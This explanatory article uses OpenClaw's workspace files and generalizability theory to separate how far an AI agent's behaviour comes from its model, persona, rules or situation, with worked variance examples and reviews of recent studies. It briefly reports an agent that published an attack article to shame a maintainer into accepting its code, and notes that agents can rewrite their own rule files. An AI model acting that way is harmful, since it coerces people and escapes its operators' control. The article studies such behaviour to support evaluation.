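# How much of an AI agent's behavior comes from its model, its persona or its rules

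## The layers of a deployed agent and the question about them

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to carry out tasks. It reads files, sends messages and runs other programs, often over many steps and without a person approving each one. The language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers usually add a description of who the agent is, instructions about what it may and may not do, and software that connects the model to tools and keeps notes from earlier work.

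Two agents can therefore behave differently because they have different models, personas or rules, or because they met different circumstances. Someone whose agent misbehaves has to know whether to change the model or rewrite the persona or rules, and someone who tests an agent has to know whether the result applies to the model in general or only to one setup. Researchers disagree about how much each factor contributes. Some studies point to the persona and others to the model or the situation, partly because they examine different questions.

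Suppose two online shops use agents to decide on refunds, and both allow refunds of up to $100 for 30 days after delivery. On day 34, a customer at each shop writes that a $60 kettle came with a cracked lid and asks for the money back. One agent politely refuses and the other grants the refund, but the reason for the difference isn't clear from their replies.

### What an OpenClaw agent consists of

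OpenClaw, which appeared in late 2025, is a framework for running agents. It is a convenient case because operators configure its agents mostly through plain text files, which sit in one folder called the workspace. *Agent workspace*, part of the project's documentation, describes these files.

The *underlying model* is the trained language model that runs the agent. The term includes post-training, in which developers shape a general text predictor into an assistant. In OpenClaw, a configuration file outside the workspace names the provider and model. According to OpenClaw's *Models CLI*, a new installation with an OpenAI key selects GPT-6 Astra, and an operator can list fallback models to try in order when the first choice fails. The refund agent may therefore use one model on Monday and another during an outage on Tuesday, while its name and written character stay the same.

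The *persona prompt* is text that describes the agent's identity, character and tone. OpenClaw stores it in a file called SOUL.md. The default version, reproduced in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." and continues with instructions to have opinions and to be resourceful and competent. A smaller file, IDENTITY.md, holds the agent's name, its "vibe" and an emoji.

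*Rules*, which many people call guardrails, are written instructions about what the agent may, must or must not do. They belong in AGENTS.md. The "Red Lines" section of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* forbids sharing private data with outsiders and requires confirmation before destructive actions that the user did not request. Another section separates what the agent may do freely from what it must ask about first. The shop's 30-day limit would go in this file.

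The *situation* is everything else the agent meets: the task and its framing, the other party, the conversation history and the stored memory. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes memory as ordinary text files with "no hidden state". USER.md holds the user's stable preferences, MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, and a dated note records each day's work.

The *scaffold* is the software around all of this that gives the model tools, keeps its state and turns its output into actions. Here the scaffold is OpenClaw.

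| Layer | Where it sits in OpenClaw | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Configuration file outside the workspace | The model that reads the complaint and writes the decision |
| Persona prompt | SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md | "You are warm and patient" |
| Rules | AGENTS.md | "Refund up to $100 within 30 days of delivery" |
| Situation | Incoming messages, tool results, memory files | Day 34, a cracked lid, a note that this customer returned a toaster in May |
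| Scaffold | The OpenClaw program | The tool that pays the money |

### How the files reach the model

A file on disk affects a language model only after a program copies its text into the model's input. OpenClaw does this by building a system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the conversation. OpenClaw's *System prompt* lists the parts in order. The first sections, written by OpenClaw's developers, contain guidance on tools, an instruction to keep working until the task is done or blocked, and a short safety reminder against seeking power or bypassing oversight. The text of the workspace files follows, including AGENTS.md, SOUL.md and, when it exists, MEMORY.md. Details that change from turn to turn, such as the messaging channel, come next, followed by the conversation with the customer. Tool results are added as the agent works, so the kettle's delivery date appears only after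 the agent looks up the order.

The shop's operator has written only part of the agent's instructions. If the operator left SOUL.md and AGENTS.md blank, OpenClaw would skip them, and the model would still receive the developers' sections.

The model doesn't always receive everything the operator writes. By default, OpenClaw cuts each file at 20,000 characters and all files together at 60,000. If a shop pastes a forty-page returns policy into AGENTS.md, the clause on damaged goods near the end may never reach the model unless the agent opens the file itself. Agents can also hand work to sub-agents, whose sessions receive AGENTS.md but not SOUL.md. If the refund agent has a sub-agent check a customer's order history, the sub-agent works with the shop's rules but not the persona.

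When an edit takes effect also depends on the framework. In the version that *Agents of Chaos* (2026) documents, OpenClaw inserts the files on every turn, so a change takes effect at the next message. Hermes, an agent framework with the same division between SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, assembles its context when a session starts, so Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* advises restarting the session after an edit. If a tester changes the persona during a Hermes session without restarting, the agent keeps using the old one, and the test can't show what the change does.

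### Where the borders blur

The layers are easy to define but hard to separate. Even the default files mix persona and rules. SOUL.md has a section headed "Boundaries", with entries such as "Never send half-baked replies to messaging surfaces", which is a rule in the ordinary sense. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* reserves AGENTS.md for operating rules, yet it lists "boundaries" among the contents of SOUL.md. AGENTS.md also contains persona material: its opening assigns personality and tone to SOUL.md, but a later section headed "React Like a Human" covers when to express humor.

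Experiments have the same problem. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, gave one of their thirteen agents, Oracle, a SOUL.md that describes a cryptic, calm character and also contains the instruction "Never ask questions." If Oracle asks no questions, either the character or the instruction may be the cause. A study that swaps whole files measures the combined effect of everything in them. To separate the effects of personas and rules, a researcher has to sort the sentences by what they do, and some are hard to classify. "You are generous" describes a character and "Approve any refund under $20" is a rule, but "Give the customer the benefit of the doubt" could be either. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a guide to the forensic analysis of OpenClaw, treats the files and the prompt built from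 them as one "configured identity and behavioral policy".

The model and the persona are also hard to separate. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that post-training refines one particular character, the Assistant, out of the many that a model has learned to simulate. On this account, an agent with an empty SOUL.md still has the persona its developer trained into it, and a persona file modifies that persona. A "no persona" condition would therefore differ from model to model.

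When an operator selects a GPT-5 model through the OpenAI plugins, OpenClaw inserts extra instructions written for that model family. By default, these include an instruction to use a friendlier tone. An operator who switches the refund agent from GPT-5.5 to a Claude model therefore also removes the instruction about tone, without editing any file. Anyone who then compares the two agents will attribute the effects of both changes to the model.

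Situations can also change the other layers, because the agent can edit its own files. The default SOUL.md ends with "This file is yours to evolve", and the default AGENTS.md tells the agent to record lessons there or in the relevant skill file. Suppose a customer proves with a photograph that the refund agent wrongly refused a claim, and the agent adds a line about asking for photographs. It will then apply a lesson from one customer's claim to every customer, although the operator edited nothing. Wilson and colleagues withheld write access to SOUL.md from their agents to prevent this kind of drift. Memory files can also read like rules, since OpenClaw's instructions for USER.md say to write preferences as commands that begin with words like "Always" or "Never".

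The distinction between a rule and a mechanism that enforces it holds up well. OpenClaw describes the safety guardrails in its system prompt as "advisory, not enforcement" and tells operators who want hard limits to use tool permissions, approval steps and sandboxing. Anthropic likewise says that the model in Claude Code, its programming agent, treats instruction files as context, and that operators who want to block an action whatever the model decides should use a hook, a small program that runs before the action. In the shop's AGENTS.md, "Refund no more than $100" is a rule, which the model may misread or disregard. A payment tool that rejects any amount above $100 is part of the scaffold and works the same way with every model and persona.

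Even the default agent changes over time. The default AGENTS.md that Wilson and colleagues print, from an April 2026 release, required the agent to ask before sending emails or public posts. By November, the template let the agent send messages without asking if the user had requested them, but still required it to ask before taking actions nobody had requested. Two researchers who each report on an unmodified OpenClaw agent may therefore have tested agents with different rules.

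### Three questions that people run together

In early 2026 an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, who had rejected its code. Shambaugh describes the article in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* as an attempt to shame him into accepting the changes. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator had switched the agent between several models.

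Asking which layer was responsible can mean at least three things: whether a different SOUL.md would have prevented the article, why this agent attacked a maintainer when other agents did not after similar rejections, or whether a company that uses one of the same models should expect such conduct from its own agents. A single incident is not enough to answer any of these, because it offers no comparison.

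Suppose a tester has four versions of the refund agent, one for each combination of two models and two personas. The tester sends each version 100 requests that fall outside the shop's rules and counts how many refunds it approves. The figures are invented.

| | Brisk persona | Warm persona |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 30 |
| Model B | 10 | 14 |

**What changes if I edit this layer?** This is the operator's question. A shop that runs model A and replaces the brisk persona with the warm one will approve 26 more of every hundred improper refund requests. With model B, the same edit will lead to only 4 more approvals. The warm persona's effect depends on the model, rules and customers, but an operator only needs to know the effect in their own shop. They can measure it by testing their agent on typical requests before and after the edit, with everything else held constant.

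**What accounts for the differences among agents in use?** The answer depends on which agents people run. Imagine a marketplace of fifty shops that all use model A, half with the brisk persona and half with the warm one. The persona accounts for all the differences in their approval counts, although changing the model would alter all fifty agents. If all fifty shops instead used the brisk persona and half ran each model, the model would account for all the differences. The four agents are the same in both cases, and only the mix differs. A layer can therefore have a large effect when someone edits it but explain little of the variation among agents in use, because everyone has set it the same way. This answer is of little use to the operator of one shop. The marketplace needs it to decide where to look when some shops pay out far more than others, and an evaluator needs it to judge which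 conditions vary enough in practice to include in a test.

**Would a test result hold under other settings?** An evaluator who tests both models with the brisk persona will report that model A is stricter, because it approves 4 improper refunds and model B approves 10. With the warm persona, model A approves 30 and model B approves 14. Both tests are accurate, but if the evaluator publishes the first result as a fact about the models, it will mislead a shop that uses a warm persona. Psychologists have long faced the same problem with examinations, where a candidate's mark may depend on which questions came up and who graded them. They developed a statistical method to deal with it, called generalizability theory.

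The evaluator also has to decide what the score describes. If it describes one configured agent, with the model, persona and rules the shop will use, then testing the brisk persona is enough for a shop that uses it, and the evaluator need only vary the customers and their requests. If it describes model A, the evaluator must also vary the persona, because other shops will write their own.

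## How variation in behavior is split into sources

Psychologists usually judge a test by its reliability, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how consistently the test ranks people. In classical test theory, an observed score is a true score plus an error. Psychologists can estimate reliability by giving the test twice or by comparing two graders, but these methods detect different errors, and neither shows which source of error is largest.

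Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam replaced the single error with several. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, traces the core of their theory to technical reports from 1960 and 1961. The first journal article followed in 1963, and in 1972 the four published the full account as a book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. They used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a dataset among the factors of an experiment. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) lists applications of this method to testing from 1936 onward. Cronbach and his colleagues added a framework in which researchers state which conditions of a measurement could have been different, then estimate how much the scores depend on each.

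*Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) describes a 1978 study in which two interviewers each spoke to twenty disaster survivors and two raters scored every interview for anxiety. Variance, the average squared distance of scores from their mean, was 1.84 for real differences among survivors. Disagreement between raters about which survivors were more anxious added only 0.27, but the same kind of disagreement between interviewers added 1.82, almost as much as the differences the study was meant to detect. Checking only the raters would have missed how heavily the ranking of survivors depended on who interviewed them. With two interviewers and two raters, the ranking had a reliability of 0.56. The predicted reliability would rise to 0.61 with two more raters, or to 0.70 with two more interviewers instead.

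### Facets, objects and universes

A *facet* is a condition that can vary between measurements, and a *level* is one value of it. In the survivor study, interviewers and raters were facets with two levels each. The scores were meant to describe the survivors, who were the *object of measurement*.

The *universe of generalization* is the set of conditions over which a conclusion is meant to hold. Cronbach and colleagues defined a person's universe score, which replaces the true score, as roughly the "mean score over all acceptable observations". If an evaluator wants to describe model A in general, its universe score is its average over every acceptable persona, refund policy and customer, whereas evaluating it for a single shop means averaging over customers only.

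A persona's effect on the score is therefore error for the evaluator but part of what the shop wants to measure. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* states the principle that "what constitutes error is a matter of definition".

Shavelson and Webb describe Cardinet and colleagues' principle of symmetry, under which any facet in a dataset can become the object of measurement. For example, a researcher with scores from ten models and ten personas can compare the models and treat the personas as a source of error, or do the reverse.

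Researchers first conduct a *G study* to estimate how much variation each facet and combination of facets contributes. They then use these estimates in a *D study* to predict how dependable a planned evaluation would be.

### The variance model for an agent

Suppose a tester combines every model (m) with every persona (p), every set of rules (r) and every situation (s), all in the same scaffold. This is a crossed design. Generalizability theory expresses each score as an overall mean, μ, plus a series of effects, ν:

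X = μ + ν(m) + ν(p) + ν(r) + ν(s)
 + ν(mp) + ν(mr) + ν(ms) + ν(pr) + ν(ps) + ν(rs)
 + ν(mpr) + ν(mps) + ν(mrs) + ν(prs) + ν(mprs,e)

The main effect ν(m) is the difference between one model's average across everything else and the overall mean. The interaction ν(mp) is what remains of the average for one model and persona after subtracting the overall mean and their separate effects. The last term combines the four-way interaction with differences between identical runs (e). The tester can separate the two only by running each combination more than once.

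In a random-effects model, the tester treats the levels of each facet as a sample from a larger population. The effects are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total:

σ²(X) = σ²(m) + σ²(p) + σ²(r) + σ²(s) + σ²(mp) + … + σ²(mprs,e)

The fifteen terms on the right-hand side are called *variance components*. If the score is the number of improper refunds an agent approves, the main effects and two-way interactions mean the following.

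| Component | What a large value means for refund agents |
|---|---|
| Model | Some models approve more than others, whatever the persona, rules and situation |
| Persona | Some personas lead to more approvals with nearly every model |
| Rules | Some policies lead to more improper approvals with nearly every agent |
| Situation | Some requests, such as one with a photograph of the damage, win over nearly every agent |
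| Model × persona | A warm persona makes one model lenient and barely affects another |
| Model × rules | One model obeys a short prohibition, while another obeys only if the rule includes a reason |
| Model × situation | One model gives way to angry customers and another to polite ones |
| Persona × rules | A warm persona undermines a vague rule but not an exact dollar limit |
| Persona × situation | A warm persona matters when a customer describes a hardship but not when the request is one line long |
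| Rules × situation | An exact deadline settles late claims but leaves claims about damaged goods open |

The persona component covers only a persona's average effect across models, rules and situations. If a persona makes half the models lenient and the other half strict, it may have almost no main effect but a very large interaction with the model.

*Reliability in Educational Measurement* recommends crossed designs because they let researchers estimate every component separately. If each shop in a study had its own persona and its own rules, the two would always change together, and researchers could not separate their effects.

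### Eight scores worked by hand

In a smaller example with invented figures, a tester runs two models with two personas, sends each agent 100 improper requests, counts the approvals, and repeats the whole test once.

| | Persona X | Persona Y | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20, 24 | 60, 64 | 42 |
| Model B | 30, 34 | 30, 34 | 32 |
| Mean | 27 | 47 | 37 |

The tester adds up squared distances for each source. Each model's mean is 5 points from the overall mean of 37, so the model's sum over the eight scores is 8 × 5² = 200. Each persona's mean is 10 points from the overall mean, which gives 8 × 10² = 800. For the interaction, the tester predicts each cell's mean from the separate effects of model and persona. Model A is 5 above the overall mean and persona X is 10 below it, so their cell should average 37 + 5 − 10 = 32, but it averages 22, which is 10 lower. The other three cells also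 differ from their predictions by 10, so the interaction adds another 8 × 10² = 800. Each score is 2 points from its cell's mean, which adds 8 × 2² = 32 for differences between runs. The total is 1,832.

*Eta squared* is each factor's share of the total variation. The persona accounts for 44% (800/1,832), four times the model's 11%. The interaction accounts for another 44% and the runs for 2%.

To estimate the variance components, the tester divides each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent comparisons behind it, to get a mean square. The degrees of freedom are 1 each for the model, the persona and their interaction, and 4 for the runs. Under the random-effects model, each mean square has an expected value, its average over many repetitions of the study, that depends on the variance components. The tester sets these expected values equal to the observed mean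 squares and solves for the components, starting with the runs, then the interaction, and then the model and the persona.

| Source | Mean square | Expected mean square | Estimated component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 200 | σ²(e) + 2σ²(mp) + 4σ²(m) | (200 − 800)/4 = −150 |
| Persona | 800 | σ²(e) + 2σ²(mp) + 4σ²(p) | (800 − 800)/4 = 0 |
| Model × persona | 800 | σ²(e) + 2σ²(mp) | (800 − 8)/2 = 396 |
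| Runs | 8 | σ²(e) | 8 |

A variance can't be negative, so the tester replaces −150 with 0. The components then add up to 404, with 98% from the interaction and 2% from the runs. The persona's share falls from 44% to 0%.

The persona's share is zero because the interaction alone could have produced the difference between the persona means. Those means, 27 and 47, have a variance of 200. Each mean averages only two models, so this variance includes 198 from the interaction (half the interaction variance) and 2 from the runs (a quarter of the run variance). Together these make up the full 200, leaving nothing for an effect that persona Y would have on models in general. The model means, 42 and 32, have a variance of only 50, so subtracting the same 200 gives an estimate of −150 for the model's variance.

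A negative estimate therefore means that the averages are closer together than expected given the other sources of variation. Shavelson and Webb say this can happen by chance in a small sample or because the statistical model doesn't fit the data. Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing the negative value with zero, including in any later equations. Shavelson and Webb call this reasonable but warn that it biases the estimates.

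### Existing levels and new levels

Both sets of shares are correct. In *Analysis of variance*, Gelman (2005) explains that fixed effects are used for conclusions about the existing levels of a factor, and random effects for conclusions about new ones. Eta squared describes the eight scores in this test, where persona Y averaged 20 more approvals than the other persona. That is enough for a company that uses only these two models and personas. The random-effects estimate applies to untested models and personas. Persona Y added 40 approvals with model A and none with model B, so its effect with a third model is hard to predict.

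A facet is *fixed* if the conclusion covers only the levels in the study and *random* if those levels represent a larger set. For example, a company with three official personas would treat persona as fixed, while a marketplace where shops write their own personas would treat it as random.

Few researchers draw personas or models at random from a list. The psychologist Loevinger raised a similar objection about tests in 1965, arguing that developers choose items by expert judgment, so a theory of random sampling misrepresents what they do. Shavelson and Webb answer that researchers may treat a facet, such as persona, as random if the levels they left out could have replaced those they used, a condition called exchangeability. In an agent study, researchers have to judge whether their personas meet this condition. Ten personas taken from working shops plausibly do, since ten others could have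 been used instead. If a researcher writes two personas to be as different as possible, they don't meet the condition, and they will tend to make persona look more important than it is among ordinary shops.

*Discussion of "Analysis of variance"*, a published comment on Gelman's article, questions whether the variance among a fixed set of levels is often worth knowing. Someone who cares about particular treatments usually wants to rank them and know the differences between them. The operator of a refund agent, for example, would find "persona Y adds 40 approvals with model A" more useful than "the persona explains 44% of the variance".

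### Why two levels are too few

The 98% for the interaction is calculated correctly, but it is a poor estimate because a mean square with one degree of freedom varies widely from sample to sample. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the mean square will fall between a thousandth of its expected value and five times that value in 95% of studies. If one of the four cells, model B with persona Y, had scored 50 and 54 instead of 30 and 34, the same calculation would attribute 79% to the persona and 19% to the interaction.

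More runs wouldn't reduce the uncertainty, which comes from the number of models and personas. In simulations by Smith that Shavelson and Webb review, a crossed design with two facets needed at least eight levels of each to give stable estimates. Other simulations produced many negative estimates when a facet had about five levels. In the *Rejoinder to "Analysis of variance"*, Gelman also considers five levels too few to easily estimate variation in a wider population.

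Recent work on language models has the same difficulty. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulates a study in which three models grade 120 pieces of writing. The estimated variance in how severely the models grade is 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how language models reinforce one-sided emotional attachment, used four characters aged from 22 to 58. Differences between the characters accounted for 3.1% of the random variation in the overall score. The researchers had decided in advance to call this effect negligible only if its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) was below 15% of the residual standard deviation. It was about 20%, so they reported the effect as minor and noted that four characters are few.

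### Other ways to estimate the components

Solving for expected mean squares works well when every combination has the same number of scores. Agent studies are often missing scores because some runs crash or a model is too expensive to test in every combination. Many researchers therefore use *restricted maximum likelihood* (REML), which finds the components that make the observed differences most probable, usually with none allowed below zero. In Kishore's complete dataset, REML and mean squares gave the same estimates to three decimals. After Kishore deleted 3% of the scores at random, no component changed by more than 0.001.

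The two methods can disagree when a mean-square estimate is negative, as in the eight-score example. With the model component held at zero, the mean squares for the model and the interaction have the same expected value, and REML in effect averages them: (200 + 800)/2 = 500. The persona component becomes (800 − 500)/4 = 75, or 23% of the variance, and the interaction becomes (500 − 8)/2 = 246, or 75%. The persona's share for the same eight scores is therefore 44%, 0% or 23%, depending on the analysis. The 44% differs from the other two because it describes only the tested levels. The 0% and 23% differ only because the two methods treat the negative estimate differently, which is further evidence that little can be learned from two levels.

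*Bayesian* estimation starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible values for each component, and updates it with the data. This gives a range of values with probabilities attached, and a suitable prior excludes negative values. Researchers can carry this uncertainty into later calculations. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) computed reliability coefficients from many draws of the components, so each coefficient had its own interval.

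Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, chose a Bayesian fit because public rankings of agents leave many combinations of models and scaffolds untested. They caution that a prior can produce an estimate where the data are thin but can't supply a missing comparison. If one group of models ran only in one scaffold and another group only in a second, the data could not separate the effects of the models from those of the scaffolds. With only two models and two personas, a Bayesian estimate would depend heavily on the prior.

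### Yes/no outcomes

Percentages are an awkward scale for outcomes with only two possibilities, such as approving or refusing a refund request. A persona that raises the approval rate by 3 percentage points quadruples approvals if the rate was 1%, but hardly changes the agent's behavior if it was 50%.

Researchers therefore often work with log-odds, also called the logit scale. If p is the probability of approval, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). The rise from 1% to 4% is 1.42 on this scale, and the rise from 50% to 53% is 0.12. The main effects and interactions add up as before, but their sum, η, is now the log-odds of approval instead of the score.

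To turn the components into shares, researchers also have to assign a variance to the remaining randomness. Hardy and colleagues take the standard approach of modeling each decision with a hidden quantity, z = η + ε, where the answer is yes whenever z is above zero. The random part, ε, follows the standard logistic distribution, whose variance is π²/3, or about 3.29. The scale of z can't be estimated from yes/no data, so researchers fix it by convention, which makes this variance the same in every study. If the components for models, personas, rules, situations and their interactions also add up to 3.29, they explain half of the variance in z.

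*The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient* (Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth, 2017) describes an alternative called the observation-level variance. For single yes/no outcomes it is about 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 when half the answers are yes and 26 when only 4% are. If the components total 3.29, the explained share is 45% in the first case and 11% in the second, instead of 50% in both. Either variance is legitimate, but a researcher must use only one and say which.

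The choice of scale can create or remove an interaction. Suppose a warm persona raises refund approvals from 1% to 4% with one model and from 20% to 51% with another. In percentage points, the persona's effect is about ten times as large with the second model. In log-odds, the effect is nearly the same for both, so there is almost no interaction. An operator who pays for the refunds will care about the percentages.

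### Two kinds of error and two coefficients

An evaluator who has estimated the components can work out how far a test result is likely to be from the universe score. Suppose the object of measurement is the model, and the evaluator averages each model's results over n(p) personas, n(r) sets of rules and n(s) situations.

If the purpose is to rank models, only the interactions that involve the model matter. A persona that adds ten approvals to every model leaves their order unchanged. The *relative error* variance is:

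σ²(δ) = σ²(mp)/n(p) + σ²(mr)/n(r) + σ²(ms)/n(s)
 + σ²(mpr)/(n(p)n(r)) + σ²(mps)/(n(p)n(s)) + σ²(mrs)/(n(r)n(s))
 + σ²(mprs,e)/(n(p)n(r)n(s))

If the purpose is to find out whether a model stays below a limit, such as five improper approvals per hundred, those ten extra approvals matter a great deal. The *absolute error* variance adds everything that shifts all models together:

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(p)/n(p) + σ²(r)/n(r) + σ²(s)/n(s)
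 + σ²(pr)/(n(p)n(r)) + σ²(ps)/(n(p)n(s)) + σ²(rs)/(n(r)n(s))
 + σ²(prs)/(n(p)n(r)n(s))

Each kind of error has a matching coefficient between 0 and 1:

Generalizability coefficient: Eρ² = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(δ))

Dependability coefficient: Φ = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(Δ))

The generalizability coefficient describes how well the test would reproduce the ranking of the models under new conditions, and the dependability coefficient, Φ, describes how well it would reproduce their actual scores. Φ is never the larger of the two. In Brennan's example of a writing test with three essay topics and two raters, the variance among students is 0.25, the relative error variance is 0.09 and the absolute error variance is 0.12. The generalizability coefficient is therefore 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74, and Φ is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.12) = 0.68.

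Brennan then treats the three topics as fixed, so the interaction between students and topics counts toward the universe score instead of the error. The coefficients rise to 0.88 and 0.86 with the same test and data, but the conclusion now covers only those three topics.

The eight-score example is an extreme case of this. With personas as the objects of measurement, if the conclusion should extend to other models, the universe-score variance is 0, the relative error is 396/2 + 8/4 = 200, and the generalizability coefficient is 0. If the conclusion covers only models A and B, the interaction's 396/2 = 198 counts as universe-score variance instead of error, and the coefficient is 198/200 = 0.99. The tester can safely report that persona Y leads to more approvals than persona X on average over these two models, but has almost no basis for extending that claim to models in general.

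The formula for relative error assumes that every model is tested under the same conditions. Hardy and colleagues point out that main effects cancel out of a comparison only in that case. If model A ran with a warm persona and model B with a brisk one, the measured difference between the models would include the difference between the personas.

Repeating runs under one condition does not show how much behavior varies across conditions. In Kishore's simulation, five runs of one model with one prompt had a typical agreement of 0.93. But when other acceptable prompts and models were counted as sources of error, the generalizability coefficient was 0.74 for a single run and rose only to 0.78 with five. An agent can likewise be highly consistent under one persona and behave quite differently under another.

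### From grading essays to testing agents

The method was first applied to language models in educational testing, where the models graded in place of people. Gui (2026) reviews this work in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*. In 2024, Li, Huang, Wu and Whipple compared two versions of ChatGPT with four English teachers on 30 essays. Version 3.5 was less reliable than the teachers, and version 4 was more so. A 2025 study of 92 essays found the same pattern for an older and a newer DeepSeek model. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, had two trained people and seven AI models score 120 texts by learners of Chinese. The people's scores were more reliable overall, but the models were reasonably consistent under some conditions, particularly on storytelling tasks.

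In these studies the students are the objects of measurement, and differences among language models are error. When a model is being tested, these roles are reversed, which the principle of symmetry allows. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) covers both uses. In one analysis, three models judge whether other models' answers are safe, and the choice of judge contributes 44% of the variance in the estimated safety score. In another, the models under test answer multiple-choice questions with known answers, so no judge is necessary. For agents, Messing counts each scaffold as another version of the prompt. This is convenient for estimating a realistic margin of error, but it combines persona, rules and scaffold into one facet, so the resulting component can't show which of them mattered. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox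 with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, also takes this approach, using related statistical models to divide the variation in benchmark results.

Hardy and colleagues applied the theory to agents, using almost 31,000 runs from 22 benchmarks. The generalizability coefficient, their measure of reliability, was between 0.94 and 0.99 for combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models alone. The interaction between model and scaffold explains part of the gap. Someone choosing a finished agent benefits if its model suits its scaffold, so the interaction counts as part of the universe score. It counts as error when the goal is to rank models, because another scaffold might favor a different model.

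Researchers have also begun to divide up the effects of personas, but they don't all report the same quantity. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports shares of variation from a mixed model, the kind that REML fits, while *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) reports eta squared for three task narratives and ten personas.

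## The case that the persona matters most

A persona prompt can state exactly how an agent should behave. An operator who wants short replies can write "One precise sentence beats a paragraph", as Oracle's SOUL.md does, and a model trained to follow instructions will usually comply. Changing the model gives the operator much less control, because each model comes with habits its developer trained into it. Personas produced the widest spread of behavior in an experiment by Wilson and colleagues, who attribute this to the fact that the persona text "directly encodes desired output style".

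The account by Marks, Lindsey and Olah also supports this view. If a model has learned to simulate many characters, a description in the prompt can select one that is very different from the usual Assistant, whereas two developers' Assistants may be quite similar.

MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, looks like an example. Its operator told Shambaugh that the agent was a social experiment, according to The Shamblog. After the operator published the agent's SOUL.md, The Decoder reported that a "plain-English personality file" had driven the aggression. Shambaugh thought the file was strikingly ordinary, with none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. But the operator also sent the agent messages such as "Respond how you want", and without a comparison, we can't tell how much the file contributed.

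### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

Wilson and colleagues at Columbia University compared the three layers by running thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that is similar to Reddit. A control agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash with OpenClaw's default persona and rules. Four agents differed from it only in persona (SOUL.md), four only in model and four only in rules (AGENTS.md).

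A scheduler ran each agent about every 20 minutes, roughly 400 times in all. Each time, the agent had instructions from a shared file to check its notifications, read the 25 newest posts and comment on three that interested it. It could also write its own post if it had something to say.

The researchers designed the four personas to be as different as possible. Oracle is cryptic and rarely speaks, while Explainer explains every idea in full. Contrarian challenges popular opinions, and Mirror adopts the tone of whoever it is talking to. The four sets of rules differed in how freely the agent could act and whether it kept memories between sessions.

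| Layer varied | Mean words per post or comment | Communities joined, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Oracle 9.3, Mirror 84.3, Contrarian 122.1, Explainer 261.5 | 5, 4, 7, 9 |
| Model | GPT-5.4 95.6, Qwen 3.6 Plus 144.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 190.9, Claude Opus 4.7 215.9 | 1, 6, 1, 5 |
| Rules | Drifter 66.2, Sentinel 84.5, Maverick 89.0, Ghost 93.2 | 5, 4, 8, 11 |
| None (control) | 91.9 | 8 |

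Average length ranged from 9 to 261 words across the personas, from 96 to 216 across the four models and from 66 to 93 across the sets of rules. The Contrarian persona used about 23 question marks per 100 sentences, against the control's 8, and three times as many phrases of disagreement, such as "however" and "I disagree". The paper's abstract calls personality "the dominant behavioral lever", but the paper later concludes that no layer dominates on every measure.

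### Recalculating the spread

A range depends only on the two most extreme agents, while the variance uses all four. The figures below are simple arithmetic from the paper's tables and do not appear in the paper.

The four persona agents average 119.3 words. The squared distances from that average add up to 33,549, and dividing by 3 (one less than the number of agents) gives a variance of about 11,180. The same calculation gives variances of about 2,820 for the models and 140 for the rules.

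| Variance among the four agents | Persona | Model | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per post or comment | 11,180 | 2,820 | 140 |
| Words, without the longest and shortest average in each group | 720 | 1,080 | 10 |
| Question marks per 100 sentences | 104 | 1 | 45 |
| Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | 172 | 8 | 1 |
| Communities joined | 4.9 | 6.9 | 10 |

The variance in length across personas is four times the variance across models, but this is because of two personas, Oracle and Explainer. Without them, the variance across personas falls to about 720, a quarter of the variance across all four models. Removing the models with the longest and shortest averages as well reduces the variance across models to about 1,080, which is still larger than the variance across the remaining personas.

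Whether to drop the extremes depends on the question. Oracle and Explainer are the best evidence of what a persona can do, since an operator who wants nine-word replies can evidently get them. Contrarian and Mirror may be better guides to how much agents will differ in ordinary use, because few operators need an agent as terse as Oracle.

The persona also makes the largest difference to questions and disagreement, mostly because of the Contrarian. For the number of communities joined, the order reverses, with a variance of 10 for the rules, 6.9 for the model and 4.9 for the persona. Wilson and colleagues' figures suggest that the model affected this number, although they write that it had "surprisingly little effect". The control, which ran on Gemini, joined eight communities, while the agents on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed in the general one.

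### What the design leaves open

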